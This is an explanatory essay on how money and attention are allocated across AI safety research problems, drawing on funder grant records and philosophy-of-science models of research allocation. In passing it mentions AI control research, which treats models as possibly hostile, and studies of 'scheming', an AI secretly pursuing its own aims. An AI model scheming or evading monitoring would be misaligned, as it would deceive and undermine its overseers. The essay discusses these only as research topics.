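# Whether funding and attention are arbitrary influences on which AI safety problems get studied

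## How money and attention reach AI safety research, and what it would mean for them to be arbitrary

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. The harms range from people misusing a system, for instance to break into computer networks, to systems pursuing goals nobody gave them. Researchers divide the work into research areas, each a set of related problems and methods. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by what happens inside it. Control researchers assume that a model may be hostile and design ways to contain and monitor it. Others run evaluations, which test what a system can do or tends to do. Smaller groups work on the mathematics of agency, on interactions among many AI systems, and on law and policy. There is no settled list of areas, but Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, sorted technical work alone into 21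 in its 2025 *A Call for AI Safety Research*.

A few donors, governments and companies pay for most AI safety research. Attention, meaning the notice a problem gets apart from money, comes from researchers, forums, journalists and officials, and newcomers often use it to choose which problems to work on. People inside and outside the field disagree about whether money and attention go where the work matters most or are distributed by accident.

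### Where the money comes from

Foundations and rich donors publish the most about what they fund. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical safety, security and field-building (courses, fellowships, events and new organisations that enlarge or steer a field). It committed $351 million in 2025 and should pass $1 billion in 2026. By the rough estimates in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), that is more than the other twelve funders it profiles expect to give in total.

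Government grants are smaller, and some combine public and private money. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million, and its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the United States, DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer universities about $1.5 million each for a year's work on interpretability, control and related topics.

AI companies fund safety research mostly by employing the researchers. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company keeps safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has "for-profit value" as well as a public benefit. Companies also support outside researchers. Nvidia promised computing power, which it values at $250 million over five years, to British researchers who work on the safety and security of AI agents.

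The newest source of money is company employees who donate their shares, and it could become much larger than the others. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported that about half its staff take part in a share donation programme, with an estimated $23 billion pledged and roughly $53 billion more due from the company in matching gifts. The seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the offer price, though they may revoke those pledges. Nobody knows how much of this money will reach AI safety. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) found that global health and animal welfare charities were already hoping for some of the money.

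### One problem's path from funder to paper and back

A single case shows how a funder's opinion becomes a body of research. In November 2023, experts disagreed widely about AI agents, which are language models connected to tools so they can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Some expected agents to outperform human professionals within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few industries. Staff at Open Philanthropy concluded that existing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, could not settle the disagreement because nearly all of them consisted of self-contained questions, games or simple errands.

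The staff therefore issued a request for proposals, a public call for applications on topics the funder names. They wanted benchmarks of "consequential real-world tasks". The tasks should resemble professional work, the hardest should take an expert several hours, and scores should rise gradually as models improve, for example through partial credit. They excluded proposals to measure a model's values or its willingness to refuse harmful requests. They also considered the objection that good benchmarks might help developers build dangerous systems sooner, and judged that the benefits outweighed this risk.

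Open Philanthropy had awarded $25 million by July 2024. It recommended $2,937,000 for a group at Stanford under Percy Liang to build a benchmark of hacking ability and $2,077,350 for New York University to build another, so one call for proposals had put at least two university groups on the same topic. Carnegie Mellon received $547,452 for a project led by Graham Neubig to build a benchmark of office work, according to Open Philanthropy's grant record.

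Senior researchers then turn the money into projects for junior ones. The Stanford benchmark *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) has 27 authors. Andy Zhang conceived and designed it with advice and mentorship from the faculty, and most of the others built tasks, ran experiments or wrote code. Outside universities, training programmes that pair newcomers with mentors play a similar role.

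The funder's wording can travel the whole way. The Carnegie Mellon group, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, put "consequential real world tasks" in their subtitle. They opened with the same dispute about automation and blamed it partly on the same lack of objective benchmarks. Their scoring rule gives partial credit:

partial score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × F,

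where F is 1 if the agent completes every checkpoint and 0 if it misses any. An agent that earns 60% of the points without finishing scores 0.3. It would be a mistake, though, to read this as a funder dictating to a laboratory. Xu and Neubig had already helped to build WebArena, an earlier benchmark that Open Philanthropy cited in its call as the kind of project it would consider. The grantmakers had been reading the researchers before the researchers answered the grantmakers.

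Government attention came next, when British and American testers used Cybench and a biology benchmark called LAB-Bench to examine new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The funder cited that use in its next call, in February 2025, fifteen months after the previous one. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* noted that models were close to the top score on some existing benchmarks and asked for harder ones, with tasks that take world-class experts days.

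Open calls for applications now matter less. Staff at Coefficient Giving wrote in a 2026 post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that one such call was closed because it drew too few good applications for the gaps they most wanted to fill, and they preferred to spend the time finding founders themselves. So grantmakers, the people who decide who gets a funder's money, increasingly choose the problem and the person before any proposal exists.

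### What "arbitrary" could mean

People who call this system arbitrary may be making any of four complaints.

One is **random choice**, where the same proposals would have fared differently with another reviewer or on another day. A surprising outcome does not by itself show that the choice was random. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, expected to recommend $2–4 million in the "Freedom" track of its 2026 round but ended up recommending $31.22 million, according to Manifund. Chance could explain the difference, but so could strong applications or the preferences of Moskovitz, who had joined Tallinn as a second donor.

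**Bias toward an interest** is nearly the opposite of randomness, because anyone who knows the interest can predict the result. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through research papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start (*The perils of AI safety's insularity*). Foundations also have interests to manage, and Coefficient Giving by default donates its stakes in for-profit AI companies to a malaria charity so that its policy grants stay independent of those companies' fortunes. Personal ties raise a related worry. Ajeya Cotra, who led the 2023 benchmark call, was married to the founder of the organisation in which METR began, and the call listed METR's tasks among its examples of eligible work. Open Philanthropy disclosed the connection in the call.

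**Path dependence** means that early events, which could have gone differently, determine a later state. Open Philanthropy admitted that its 21 areas were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". If the evaluators know those areas because earlier grants built them up, an early choice can keep influencing which areas get funded for years without anyone acting in bad faith.

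The last complaint is about **decisions that were reasoned but could reasonably have gone the other way**. One clear example is the decision that benchmarks would do more good than harm. Another is the treatment of "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence" in the 2025 call. The funder considered it an important possibility that no current approach would be enough for systems far beyond human ability, but still set a high bar for proposals on new approaches. A careful person with the same evidence might have made that a favourite topic. Most research funding involves choices like these, and calling them arbitrary is harsh.

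### Three tests

It is impossible to tell from a budget's totals alone whether it is arbitrary, so the following sections use three tests. These are working tests meant to make the question answerable, not an established scale.

- **Agreement:** would equally informed funders or reviewers choose the same things? Two panels that read the same hundred proposals separately and pick mostly the same twenty would pass.
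- **Responsiveness:** do money and attention move when evidence about a problem changes? If a promising method kept failing on practical tasks and its funders went on paying for it at the same rate, they would fail.
- **Fit:** does the allocation match the best available estimates of where more work would help most? A field would fail if its experts judged a neglected risk the best use of new money and the new money kept going elsewhere.

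The tests detect different faults. Random choice lowers agreement between reviewers, while path dependence should appear as a slow response to evidence. A shared interest can pass the agreement test, since reviewers who all want the same answer will agree on it. So can fashion in a small field where reviewers have read the same forum posts. In both cases, only a comparison with independent estimates will reveal the problem. Reasonable differences of judgement also lower agreement, but people who hold them still change course when the evidence changes.

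Funders can also be more or less responsive to evidence. Coefficient Giving attributes its sharp growth to evidence that transformative AI may come sooner than its staff had thought, and to an expected wave of new donors for whom it wants organisations to be ready. The first reason is a response to evidence, but it concerns the size of the budget and does not show that money moved from one research area to another. Asking for harder benchmarks once models had mastered the old ones was a response within a topic, which is easier than abandoning the topic.

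Fit is the test that people most often misapply, by treating unequal spending as proof of a fault. The next dollar should go where it helps most, and that need not be the largest problem. Suppose problem A matters twice as much as problem B, and that returns diminish, so that the value of all work on the two is 2 ln *a* + ln *b*, where *a* and *b* are the millions of dollars that everyone together spends on each. With $90 million in all, the best split makes the next dollar equally useful on both sides:

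2/*a* = 1/*b*, which gives *a* = 60 and *b* = 30.

If AI companies already spend $60 million on A, a foundation with the remaining $30 million should give all of it to B, even though A matters twice as much. Someone who saw only the foundation's grant records would wrongly conclude that it had its priorities backwards. Differences in tractability have a similar effect, because a huge problem that nobody knows how to attack may deserve only a few exploratory grants for now.

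The same reasoning can also count against funders. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, Coefficient Giving told outside donors that it could typically offer them gifts two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety dollar from Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. This was partly because outsiders could support groups that Good Ventures was not well placed to support. The estimate is the organisation's own, made in a pitch to donors. If it is roughly right, the next dollar does more good in some places than in others, partly because of who the main donor happens to be.

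### The main positions

Defenders of AI safety funders say these funders follow reasoned estimates of importance. Coefficient Giving says it aims at the most important and neglected problems and turns down good proposals to do so.

Critics answer that a small community's tastes and the interests of companies distort the research agenda. The publication Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes funders and researchers who live and work so close together that a few ideas can dominate. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blamed the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers for the surge of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings.

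A more radical view is that money creates the concern itself, because companies profit from describing their products as dangerously powerful and researchers whose grants depend on the danger find it wherever they look. The researchers Transformer quotes on confirmation bias in studies of "scheming" (an AI system secretly pursuing its own aims) make a much milder claim. They want stricter evidence because they take the risk seriously.

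Others grant that a few people hold a great deal of power but think this is justified by the speed and expertise it allows. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, compared three months at the frontier of AI to three years elsewhere. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The organisation approved $10 million towards a new institute for mathematicians twelve days after the first conversation. Because so few people are involved in each decision, it matters a good deal whether two other people would have decided the same way.

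## What models of science predict about funders and the choice of problems

Since 1990, philosophers of science have built mathematical models of research communities. In several of them, a community whose members all judge the evidence well and reach the same conclusion does worse than one with a few stubborn or badly informed members. The models cover credit, communication and grants, and were not designed with AI safety in mind.

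### Splitting a community between two methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines European chemists in 1787. Until noon one April day, the evidence slightly favours the old phlogiston theory of combustion over Lavoisier's new one, by 0.51 to 0.49. Then Lavoisier does an experiment that reverses the figures. If every chemist is perfectly rational, they all switch from phlogiston to Lavoisier's theory at noon. Anyone in charge of chemistry would think this a poor use of chemists, because when the evidence is so close, some should work on each theory.

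To make this precise, Kitcher considers *N* researchers who want to find the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods. A "return function" gives the probability that a method succeeds when *n* people use it. One version is

p(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn)),

where *p* is the chance of success with unlimited labour and *k* measures how quickly effort pays off. The first few people add the most. Kitcher assumes that only one method can succeed and that *k* is the same for both. The best number of people for the more promising method is then

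n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

Some people should use the less promising method whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is smaller than *kN*. This is likely if the community is large, if effort pays off quickly or if the two methods are close. But if researchers ask only which method is more likely to work, they will all choose the first. Kitcher's chemists do this and never find the structure, because only the second method would have revealed it.

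The same function can describe two separate problems, which is closer to a funder's choice. Suppose 100 researchers can work on problem A or problem B, and solving either is worth the same. If *a* researchers work on A, they solve it with probability 0.6(1 − e^(−a/30)). If *b* researchers work on B, they solve it with probability 0.3(1 − e^(−b/10)). A has the higher ceiling, but B needs fewer people to get near its own. In the best split, one more person adds equally to both:

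0.02e^(−a/30) = 0.03e^(−b/10), with a + b = 100.

The answer is about 72 people on A and 28 on B, who solve 0.83 problems on average. If all 100 work on A, the average is 0.58.

Selfish researchers may come close to this without a planner. In Kitcher's second community, everyone wants a prize, and the people whose method succeeds have equal chances of winning it. Each person's chance is therefore p(n)/n, which falls as a method gets crowded, so some people switch to the less crowded one. If the prizes for A and B are equal, nobody gains by switching once 65 people are on A and 35 on B. That community solves 0.82 problems on average, almost the best possible.

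This depends on the shape of the curve. Some problems need a critical mass of people before progress speeds up, and the first person to move to such a problem has almost no chance of a prize. A large community can then stay stuck on one method even though dividing its members between methods would serve it better. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory head who can move a whole group at once. A funder can do the same by paying twenty people to start together, which is one of the better arguments for letting a few people control a lot of money.

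### Rewarding whoever comes first

Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit, and people who were days behind get little or nothing. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens argued that this rule allocates researchers efficiently when repeating a discovery brings society almost no further benefit.

Let s₁ and s₂ be the respective chances that two independent programmes, 1 and 2, make the same discovery. The chance that at least one succeeds is s₁ + s₂ − s₁s₂. An extra person in programme 1 helps only when programme 2 fails, so that person's contribution is the increase in s₁ multiplied by (1 − s₂). If researchers were rewarded only for how much they raised their own programme's chances, too many would join the weaker programme, because they would ignore how often the stronger one would have made the discovery anyway. The priority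 rule makes them take this into account, since a programme that comes second earns nothing.

Rubin and Schneider, in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, give an example in which 100 researchers are divided between two programmes. The first programme succeeds with probability s₁ = n/(n + 10) if n researchers work on it, and the second with probability s₂ = m/(m + 50) if m do. The best split is 70 to 30, which gives a 0.92 chance of discovery. If researchers were rewarded for raising their own programme's chances, they would split about 39 to 61, but the chance of discovery would fall only to 0.91. Putting everyone in the stronger programme also gives 0.91.

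Neglecting one programme does little harm here because both could lead to the same discovery. By contrast, in the example of problems A and B, ignoring B reduced the expected number of solved problems by 0.25. The harm from neglecting a research area therefore depends partly on whether another area can substitute for it. Interpretability and control might both catch a model that hides its aims, so a shortage of work on one could do limited damage if the other works. But neither does much to stop a person from using an obedient model to make a weapon.

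Kitcher and Strevens both assume that researchers know how many people work on each project and how likely each project is to succeed. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, relaxed these assumptions in a simulation of 500 researchers choosing between an easier and a harder project. Each researcher could see only colleagues within a certain distance, so those who saw few colleagues underestimated how many people were working on the easier project. When researchers could see only half as far as they needed to see everyone, most chose the easier project, a severe misallocation for a community of that size. With still less information, nobody worked on the harder one.

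Muldoon and Weisberg also modelled researchers who could see what everyone was working on but disagreed about how hard the projects were, and up to 12% ended up on the wrong project. With 500 researchers the error always favoured the easier project, but with 50 it favoured the harder one. A funder that publishes who is working on what could correct some of these errors cheaply.

Credit also depends on whom people know. Rubin and Schneider simulated discoveries that two people make independently. Everyone else credits whichever discoverer they hear about first through colleagues. Long-established researchers with many contacts usually won. When newcomers joined the programme in which people like themselves had been getting credit, a community that started at the ideal 70–30 split quickly moved away from it. But Rubin and Schneider measured the distance from the best split, not the discoveries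 lost. By their formulas, even a 50–50 split would lower the chance of discovery by less than one percentage point.

The team that finishes first doesn't usually get all the credit, either. Hill and Stein, whose work was reported in Kellogg Insight (2025), examined more than 1,600 races between teams working on the same protein structures. Papers that came second were only 2.6% less likely to be published and received 21% fewer citations over five years. Fear of losing a race may therefore do less to spread researchers across projects than Strevens's argument requires. Romero (2017) adds in *Novelty vs. Replicability* that the first discovery contributes everything only if it is true. Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to repeat 53 landmark cancer studies and succeeded with 11%, yet other researchers had cited the studies that failed to replicate about as often as the rest.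 The priority rule gives researchers little reward for checking results, so a funder that wants results checked has to pay for that work.

### When everyone hears the same results

Zollman (2007) used computer simulations to study how researchers should share results. In this kind of model, a community must find out which of two options works better, such as two medical treatments. Each researcher tries whichever looks better, shares the results with some colleagues and then reconsiders. A researcher who gives up a treatment stops collecting evidence on it. In some conditions, communities identified the better option more reliably, but more slowly, when their members knew less about one another's results.

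For example, suppose an old treatment works half the time and a new one works 60% of the time, but nobody knows this yet. Four groups each try the new treatment on ten patients and drop it if fewer than half recover. If they pool their 40 results before deciding, there is about a 7% chance that they all drop the better treatment. If they decide separately, that chance is less than 0.1%. Individual groups make more mistakes when they decide separately, and there is roughly an even chance that at least one of them drops the better treatment. But at least one group nearly always continues the work and can persuade the others later.

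Research on stomach ulcers is the usual historical example. Some doctors in the nineteenth century suspected that bacteria caused ulcers, but most researchers dropped the idea in the 1950s after a large study failed to find any bacteria in stomach tissue. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the early 1980s and won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

The diversity must also end. Zollman wrote in a later paper, quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, that limiting information and giving researchers extreme initial opinions each helped, but that doing both made disagreement last too long and was worse than either alone. *In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More?* (2017) then showed that the benefit of sparse communication disappears under many other parameter values. A community can seldom tell which values describe it, so advising researchers to communicate less is risky. A safer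 lesson is that a field should keep some people working on an unpopular option until there is good evidence against it.

Zollman's result is compatible with Muldoon and Weisberg's because the two concern different kinds of information. In Muldoon and Weisberg's model, harm came from researchers not knowing what others were working on, while in Zollman's it comes from everyone reacting to the same early findings. A field could therefore publish a full list of its projects and still encourage groups to judge for themselves which ones are failing.

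### Maps of possible research, and the case for lotteries

Real researchers have more than two options. Michael Weisberg's web page *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes models in which each point on a map is a research approach and the height of the ground there is the value of what that approach would reveal. Researchers learn the height only by exploring. In the model that Weisberg and Muldoon published in 2009, "followers" build on approaches others have tried, while "mavericks" avoid them. Mavericks found the hills faster, and adding a few of them also helped the followers.

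That result has not held up well. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson argued in 2015 that seeking novelty need not be the best strategy, and that the case for mixing strategies rested on errors in the original work. Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, found that diversity among researchers helped only when the problems were hard enough. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, groups whose members copied any solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one. If that carries over to real research, copying does less harm when researchers don't all copy the same leader.

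In all these models the researchers choose their own work. Shahar Avin, in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, added a funder. Each researcher works on a grant for two to seven years, adds the value of the finished project to the community's total, moves to the best neighbouring point on the map and applies again. Newcomers apply from random places. About one applicant in five gets money. Avin compared several ways of choosing:

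- **Peer review** funds the most valuable proposals, but only those within two steps of past or present work. Reviewers cannot judge anything further away.
- **A lottery** ignores the proposals' merits altogether.
- **"Triage"** gives half the money to the best familiar proposals and the rest by lot to unfamiliar ones.
- **An all-knowing funder** sees the true value of every proposal and serves as a benchmark.

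The map changes as people work on it. A finished project has no value left, and a major discovery makes similar projects less novel and creates a new hill of valuable projects elsewhere. Over 50 simulated years on large maps, the lottery and triage both produced more valuable knowledge than peer review. With all three kinds of change, the lottery and triage did about as well as the all-knowing funder. Peer review improved when reviewers could see farther across the map, but triage kept an advantage even when they could see four or five steps.

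The argument for a lottery is weaker than these results suggest. No project in the simulation fails and no applicant is incompetent, so the lottery never funds bad work. New hills appear in random places, which favours a funder that looks everywhere. The reply *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution than Baseline Funding?* notes that this result may be expected, because peer review favours established topics and science also needs exploration.

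The random starting places matter most. Newcomers in Avin's model propose whatever they like, while real applicants often propose what they think a funder wants. If a hundred applicants all answer the same call for benchmarks, a lottery among them will pick a benchmark. Avin warns against basing policy on a single idealised model, and trials of real grant lotteries better show how such lotteries work in practice.

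The reviewers' limited view is the most useful part of the model for AI safety. Open Philanthropy described the same limitation when it admitted that its list of research areas leaned towards what its evaluators knew. The funder in Avin's model at least receives proposals from every area, but grantmakers who look for founders themselves, as staff at Coefficient Giving increasingly do, may never receive one from outside the areas they know.

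### A rule for the next dollar

Donors need something simpler than a simulation. Many use a rule of thumb that ranks problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Written as a formula, it gives the value of one more unit of money or labour. Let *V* be the value produced, *S* the share of the problem solved and *R* the resources that everyone already spends on it. Then

dV/dR = (dV/dS) × (R · dS/dR) × (1/R).

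The first factor is importance, the value of solving a given share of the problem. The second is tractability, the share of the problem solved by a given proportional increase in resources. The third is neglectedness, which matters because an extra researcher is a larger proportional increase when ten people work on a problem than when a thousand do.

Suppose 90 of the 100 researchers work on A and 10 on B. The two problems are equally important and similarly tractable, at about 0.09 for A and 0.11 for B. But B is nine times as neglected, so an extra researcher does about eleven times as much good there. A donor who looked only at the ceilings, 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, would send that researcher to A.

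Neglect is a good sign only when work on a problem has diminishing returns. *R* cancels out of the formula, so neglect has no value in itself. If B needed a critical mass of researchers, the eleventh might achieve almost nothing. Some problems are also neglected because people tried them and made no progress.

A more serious objection is that the community receiving the money usually supplies the estimates. People who have spent years on a danger tend to be the ones who think it important, and they can judge the tractability of their own methods far better than that of untried ones. Neglectedness depends on how the field is defined. "AI safety" may be crowded while "risks from many AI systems interacting" is nearly empty, and the answer changes again if company research counts. Because the rule multiplies the three factors, errors in the same direction compound. A community that overrates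 its favourite problem by a factor of two on each will overrate the value of the next dollar spent there by a factor of eight.

Funding can also make a problem more tractable, which can later seem to justify the funding. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, point out that good datasets and benchmarks make research goals concrete and tractable and attract large research efforts. A topic that received a benchmark will then look like a better investment than one that did not, even if the two were equally promising at first.

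Defenders of the rule can reply that outsiders usually know less, and that a written estimate is easier to challenge than a hunch. Both points are fair, and they are reasons to use the rule with estimates from people who have no stake in the result, and to ask the advocates of each area to make estimates for the other areas.

### One funder or five

Now suppose a single funder pays all 100 researchers and has a 50% chance of overlooking B. If it sees B, it chooses the best split, and the researchers solve 0.83 problems on average. If it misses B, everyone works on A, and the average falls to 0.58. The overall average is 0.70.

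With five funders instead of one, each pays 20 researchers. Each funder has the same even chance of overlooking B, independently of the others, and puts 28% of its researchers on B if it notices it. All five overlook B only one time in 32. Usually two or three notice it, so B gets about 11 or 17 researchers instead of 28. That is too few, but the first people on a problem do the most good, and the average rises to 0.78. It would rise to 0.82 if funders that noticed B also noticed how little the others were spending on it and filled the gap.

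The gain comes from the five funders making different mistakes, since none of them is wiser than the sole funder. If all five rely on the same adviser, they all see B or all miss it, and the average goes back to 0.70. If they share their judgement half the time, the average is 0.74. A single foundation could get the full 0.78 by giving five of its staff separate budgets and letting them disagree. The number of donors is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the decisions unless one also knows how much the donors influence each other.

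The example covers only problems that funders overlook. Independent funders will sometimes pay for a dead end that a sole funder would have avoided. If B were worthless, moving 28 researchers to it would reduce the expected number of solved problems by only 0.03, because A already has nearly all the people it can use. The mistake would be serious if the research did harm, for example by helping developers build dangerous systems sooner.

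Funders can also change a field without changing anybody's mind. The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* describes a model in which industry money alters a field's dominant methods without corrupting any researchers. Suppose, for example, that two methods start with equal numbers of laboratories, and a company funds only those using one method, with no conditions. If the number of funded laboratories doubles each generation while the number of others stays the same, 97% of laboratories will use the favoured method after five generations. Later reviewers will mostly be experts in that method, and they may sincerely prefer it.

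### How much depends on the numbers

The figures for A and B are invented, and the conclusions depend on them. If B's ceiling were 0.03 instead of 0.3, the best split would still put 11 people on B, but ignoring it would reduce the total by only 0.01 of a solved problem, so it would hardly matter if a sole funder overlooked B. The advantage of having several funders also nearly disappears if B needs a critical mass, with progress that is slow at first and reaches its ceiling of 0.3 when 28 people work on it. Five independent funders then average 0.715 and a sole funder averages 0.712, because small, scattered grants achieve so little on such a problem.

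For AI safety, nobody knows the ceiling on each area's chance of success, how quickly effort pays off or whether an area needs a critical mass, because there is no long record of solved problems from which to estimate them. Muldoon and Weisberg also doubt that such probabilities are objective, because a theory's assumptions are either sound or faulty, and a 25% chance of success only expresses someone's confidence. If they are right, a funder cannot look up the correct return function, and two careful funders may use different ones.

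These models therefore cannot show that AI safety has too few funders, too much communication or too little work on any particular problem. But researchers could measure some of the missing quantities, such as how concentrated the money is and how often different funders support the same work.

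## What grant records show about who pays for which problems

In 2014, two organisations did nearly all the work labelled AI safety: the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. They spent $1.75 million between them, according to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). By 2016, total spending had reached about $6.6 million, and more than 50 organisations had a programme on the subject. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, estimates in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that donors gave around $9 million in 2017 and that Coefficient Giving alone gave more than $400 million in 2025. Its best guess is that philanthropic spending on AI safety up to mid-2026 totals less than $5 billion.

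These totals are less certain than they look, because nobody keeps an official record and everyone who counts defines the field differently. The 2017 count included only people who said they were working to reduce existential risk (human extinction or something comparably final) from superintelligent machines. It left out computer scientists who worked on verifying or controlling software for other reasons. It also counted company researchers at about $300,000 a year each, so a person who left a poorly funded charity for OpenAI could raise the spending counted for their work roughly tenfold without changing what they did.

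Recent figures have the same problem. Coefficient Giving reports $351 million for 2025, which is less than the 80,000 Hours figure, probably because the latter includes policy grants. Foundations that fund "AI ethics" rarely appear in safety totals. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* reports that one such programme, the Ethics and Governance of A.I. Initiative, had raised $26 million by 2017. That is nearly three times what donors gave to AI safety that year, though the money was meant to last more than a year.

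### How concentrated the money was in 2024

Published grants and programme budgets from outside funders add up to $111.2 million for 2024, the last year with a reasonably complete list of these funders. The list covers research on the dangers of highly advanced AI. It leaves out work on privacy, fairness, disinformation and jobs, as well as what companies spend on their own safety teams. Several entries are estimates.

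| Funder | 2024, $ million | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 63.6 | 57.2% | 0.327 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 13.2 | 11.9% | 0.014 |
| US National Science Foundation | 10.0 | 9.0% | 0.008 |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | 9.9 | 8.9% | 0.008 |
| Future of Life Institute | 5.0 | 4.5% | 0.002 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 4.0 | 3.6% | 0.001 |
| AI Safety Fund (set up by AI companies) | 3.0 | 2.7% | 0.001 |
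| Manifund | 1.5 | 1.3% | 0.000 |
| Others | 1.0 | 0.9% | 0.000 |

Economists measure concentration by squaring each share and adding the squares. A market with one seller scores 1, and a market with ten equal sellers scores 0.1. The AI safety list scores 0.36, about the same as a list with 2.8 equal-sized funders (1 divided by 0.36).

The number of equal funders depends a good deal on the definitions. Some funders on the list were passing on Open Philanthropy's money, which made up a quarter of the funding for the National Science Foundation's programme and, in 2022, about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income. Crediting those amounts to Open Philanthropy, and assuming that the 40% still held, lowers the number to 2.5. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a smaller firm, Conjecture, together spent an estimated $32 million a year on safety teams, though the estimate is rough and the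 plausible range is $19 million to $54 million. Including that spending, and assuming the four companies split it evenly, raises the number to 4.2.

The largest correction is to Open Philanthropy's line. The list shows $63.6 million from its public grant database, but the organisation later reported committing $168 million in 2024. With the larger figure, the table shows the equivalent of only 1.6 funders. That somewhat overstates how concentrated the funding is, because the $168 million includes security and field-building, and the other funders' rows may not. Still, an estimate of the field's budget based on the public database alone would miss well over half of what its main funder committed.

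None of this measures whether the funders think independently. In the models with several funders, independence mattered more than the number of funders. Coefficient Giving advises dozens of other AI safety donors. Julian Hazell went from making grants there to heading AI strategy at another funder, the Astralis Foundation, and the OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on disease. There are probably fewer separate judgements behind the money than there are funders, though people who change jobs don't all keep their old employer's opinions.

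### Which problems the largest funder chose

Grant databases record recipients more reliably than topics, so someone has to read the grant descriptions and sort them by topic. Barnes did this for Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants in 2024 and put 68% under evaluations. Funding for all other technical work had fallen by about 80% since 2022. Much of the evaluations share probably results from one decision, the 2023 call for benchmarks.

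The fall in everything else is harder to defend as a judgement about which problems matter, and Open Philanthropy's staff didn't defend it that way. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there, agreed with a critic that its technical safety work was too short of grantmakers for a year or two, partly because it had trouble hiring technical people. He added that when his team went looking for what it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. Both explanations may be true. The first means that for a while, whether an interpretability or theory proposal got funded depended partly on Open Philanthropy's hiring.

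The technical call of early 2025 was meant to correct this. Open Philanthropy set aside about $40 million for five months, with more available if the proposals were good enough. It publicly marked its favourite topics with a star and those where it would set a high bar with a dagger. Eight of the 21 areas got a star, including four of the five on adversarial testing, where one team tries to make a model behave safely and another tries to break it. Only one of the seven areas on making models transparent got a star, and it was for practical uses of interpretability. The funder explained that such uses had so far been limited and that looking inside a model had seldom beaten simpler methods. This is the kind of reason that counts under the responsiveness test, since disappointing results had changed what the funder asked for.

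Three areas were marked with a dagger: more transparent designs for language models, conceptual work on the risks, and wholly new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Seventeen months later, Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant ever, bigger than the whole 2024 list, for work fairly close to the third area. In July 2026, Pirate Wires (2026) reported, it committed $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit founded the month before. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, leads the group, which wants to combine mathematical theory with careful experiments and have AI systems do part of the theoretical work.

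According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the group gets $108 million outright and another $52 million if its hiring goes well and it needs the computing power. Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Part of the money is for Resolution to grant to other researchers, so the field's main funder has also created a smaller funder.

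The grant may reflect a change of mind in response to evidence. Resolution argues that AI systems have only recently become able to make real progress on theory, which would be a good reason to fund in 2026 what looked premature in 2025. The grant was also less of a break with the earlier call than it sounds, because Open Philanthropy had said in 2025 that it wanted methods that would still work on systems far beyond human ability, and it had starred one theoretical area. But a grant of this size to a month-old organisation also depends on who happened to be free to lead it. Without a well-known founder, the same evidence about AI and theory might have led to a handful of grants to universities.

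The rest of the 2026 spending went largely to groups the funder already knew. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. Redwood Research, known for its work on control, got more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, got $68 million over three years, more than double its support over the previous four. Coefficient Giving's staff encouraged these groups to propose bigger plans. One team now plans specifically for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while the others are organised by theme and allow for a range of arrival dates. If transformative AI does arrive that soon, a known group that can spend money immediately is more useful than an unknown one that needs three years to get started. But the same policy would also keep previously favoured groups the best funded if the early date turned out to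 be wrong.

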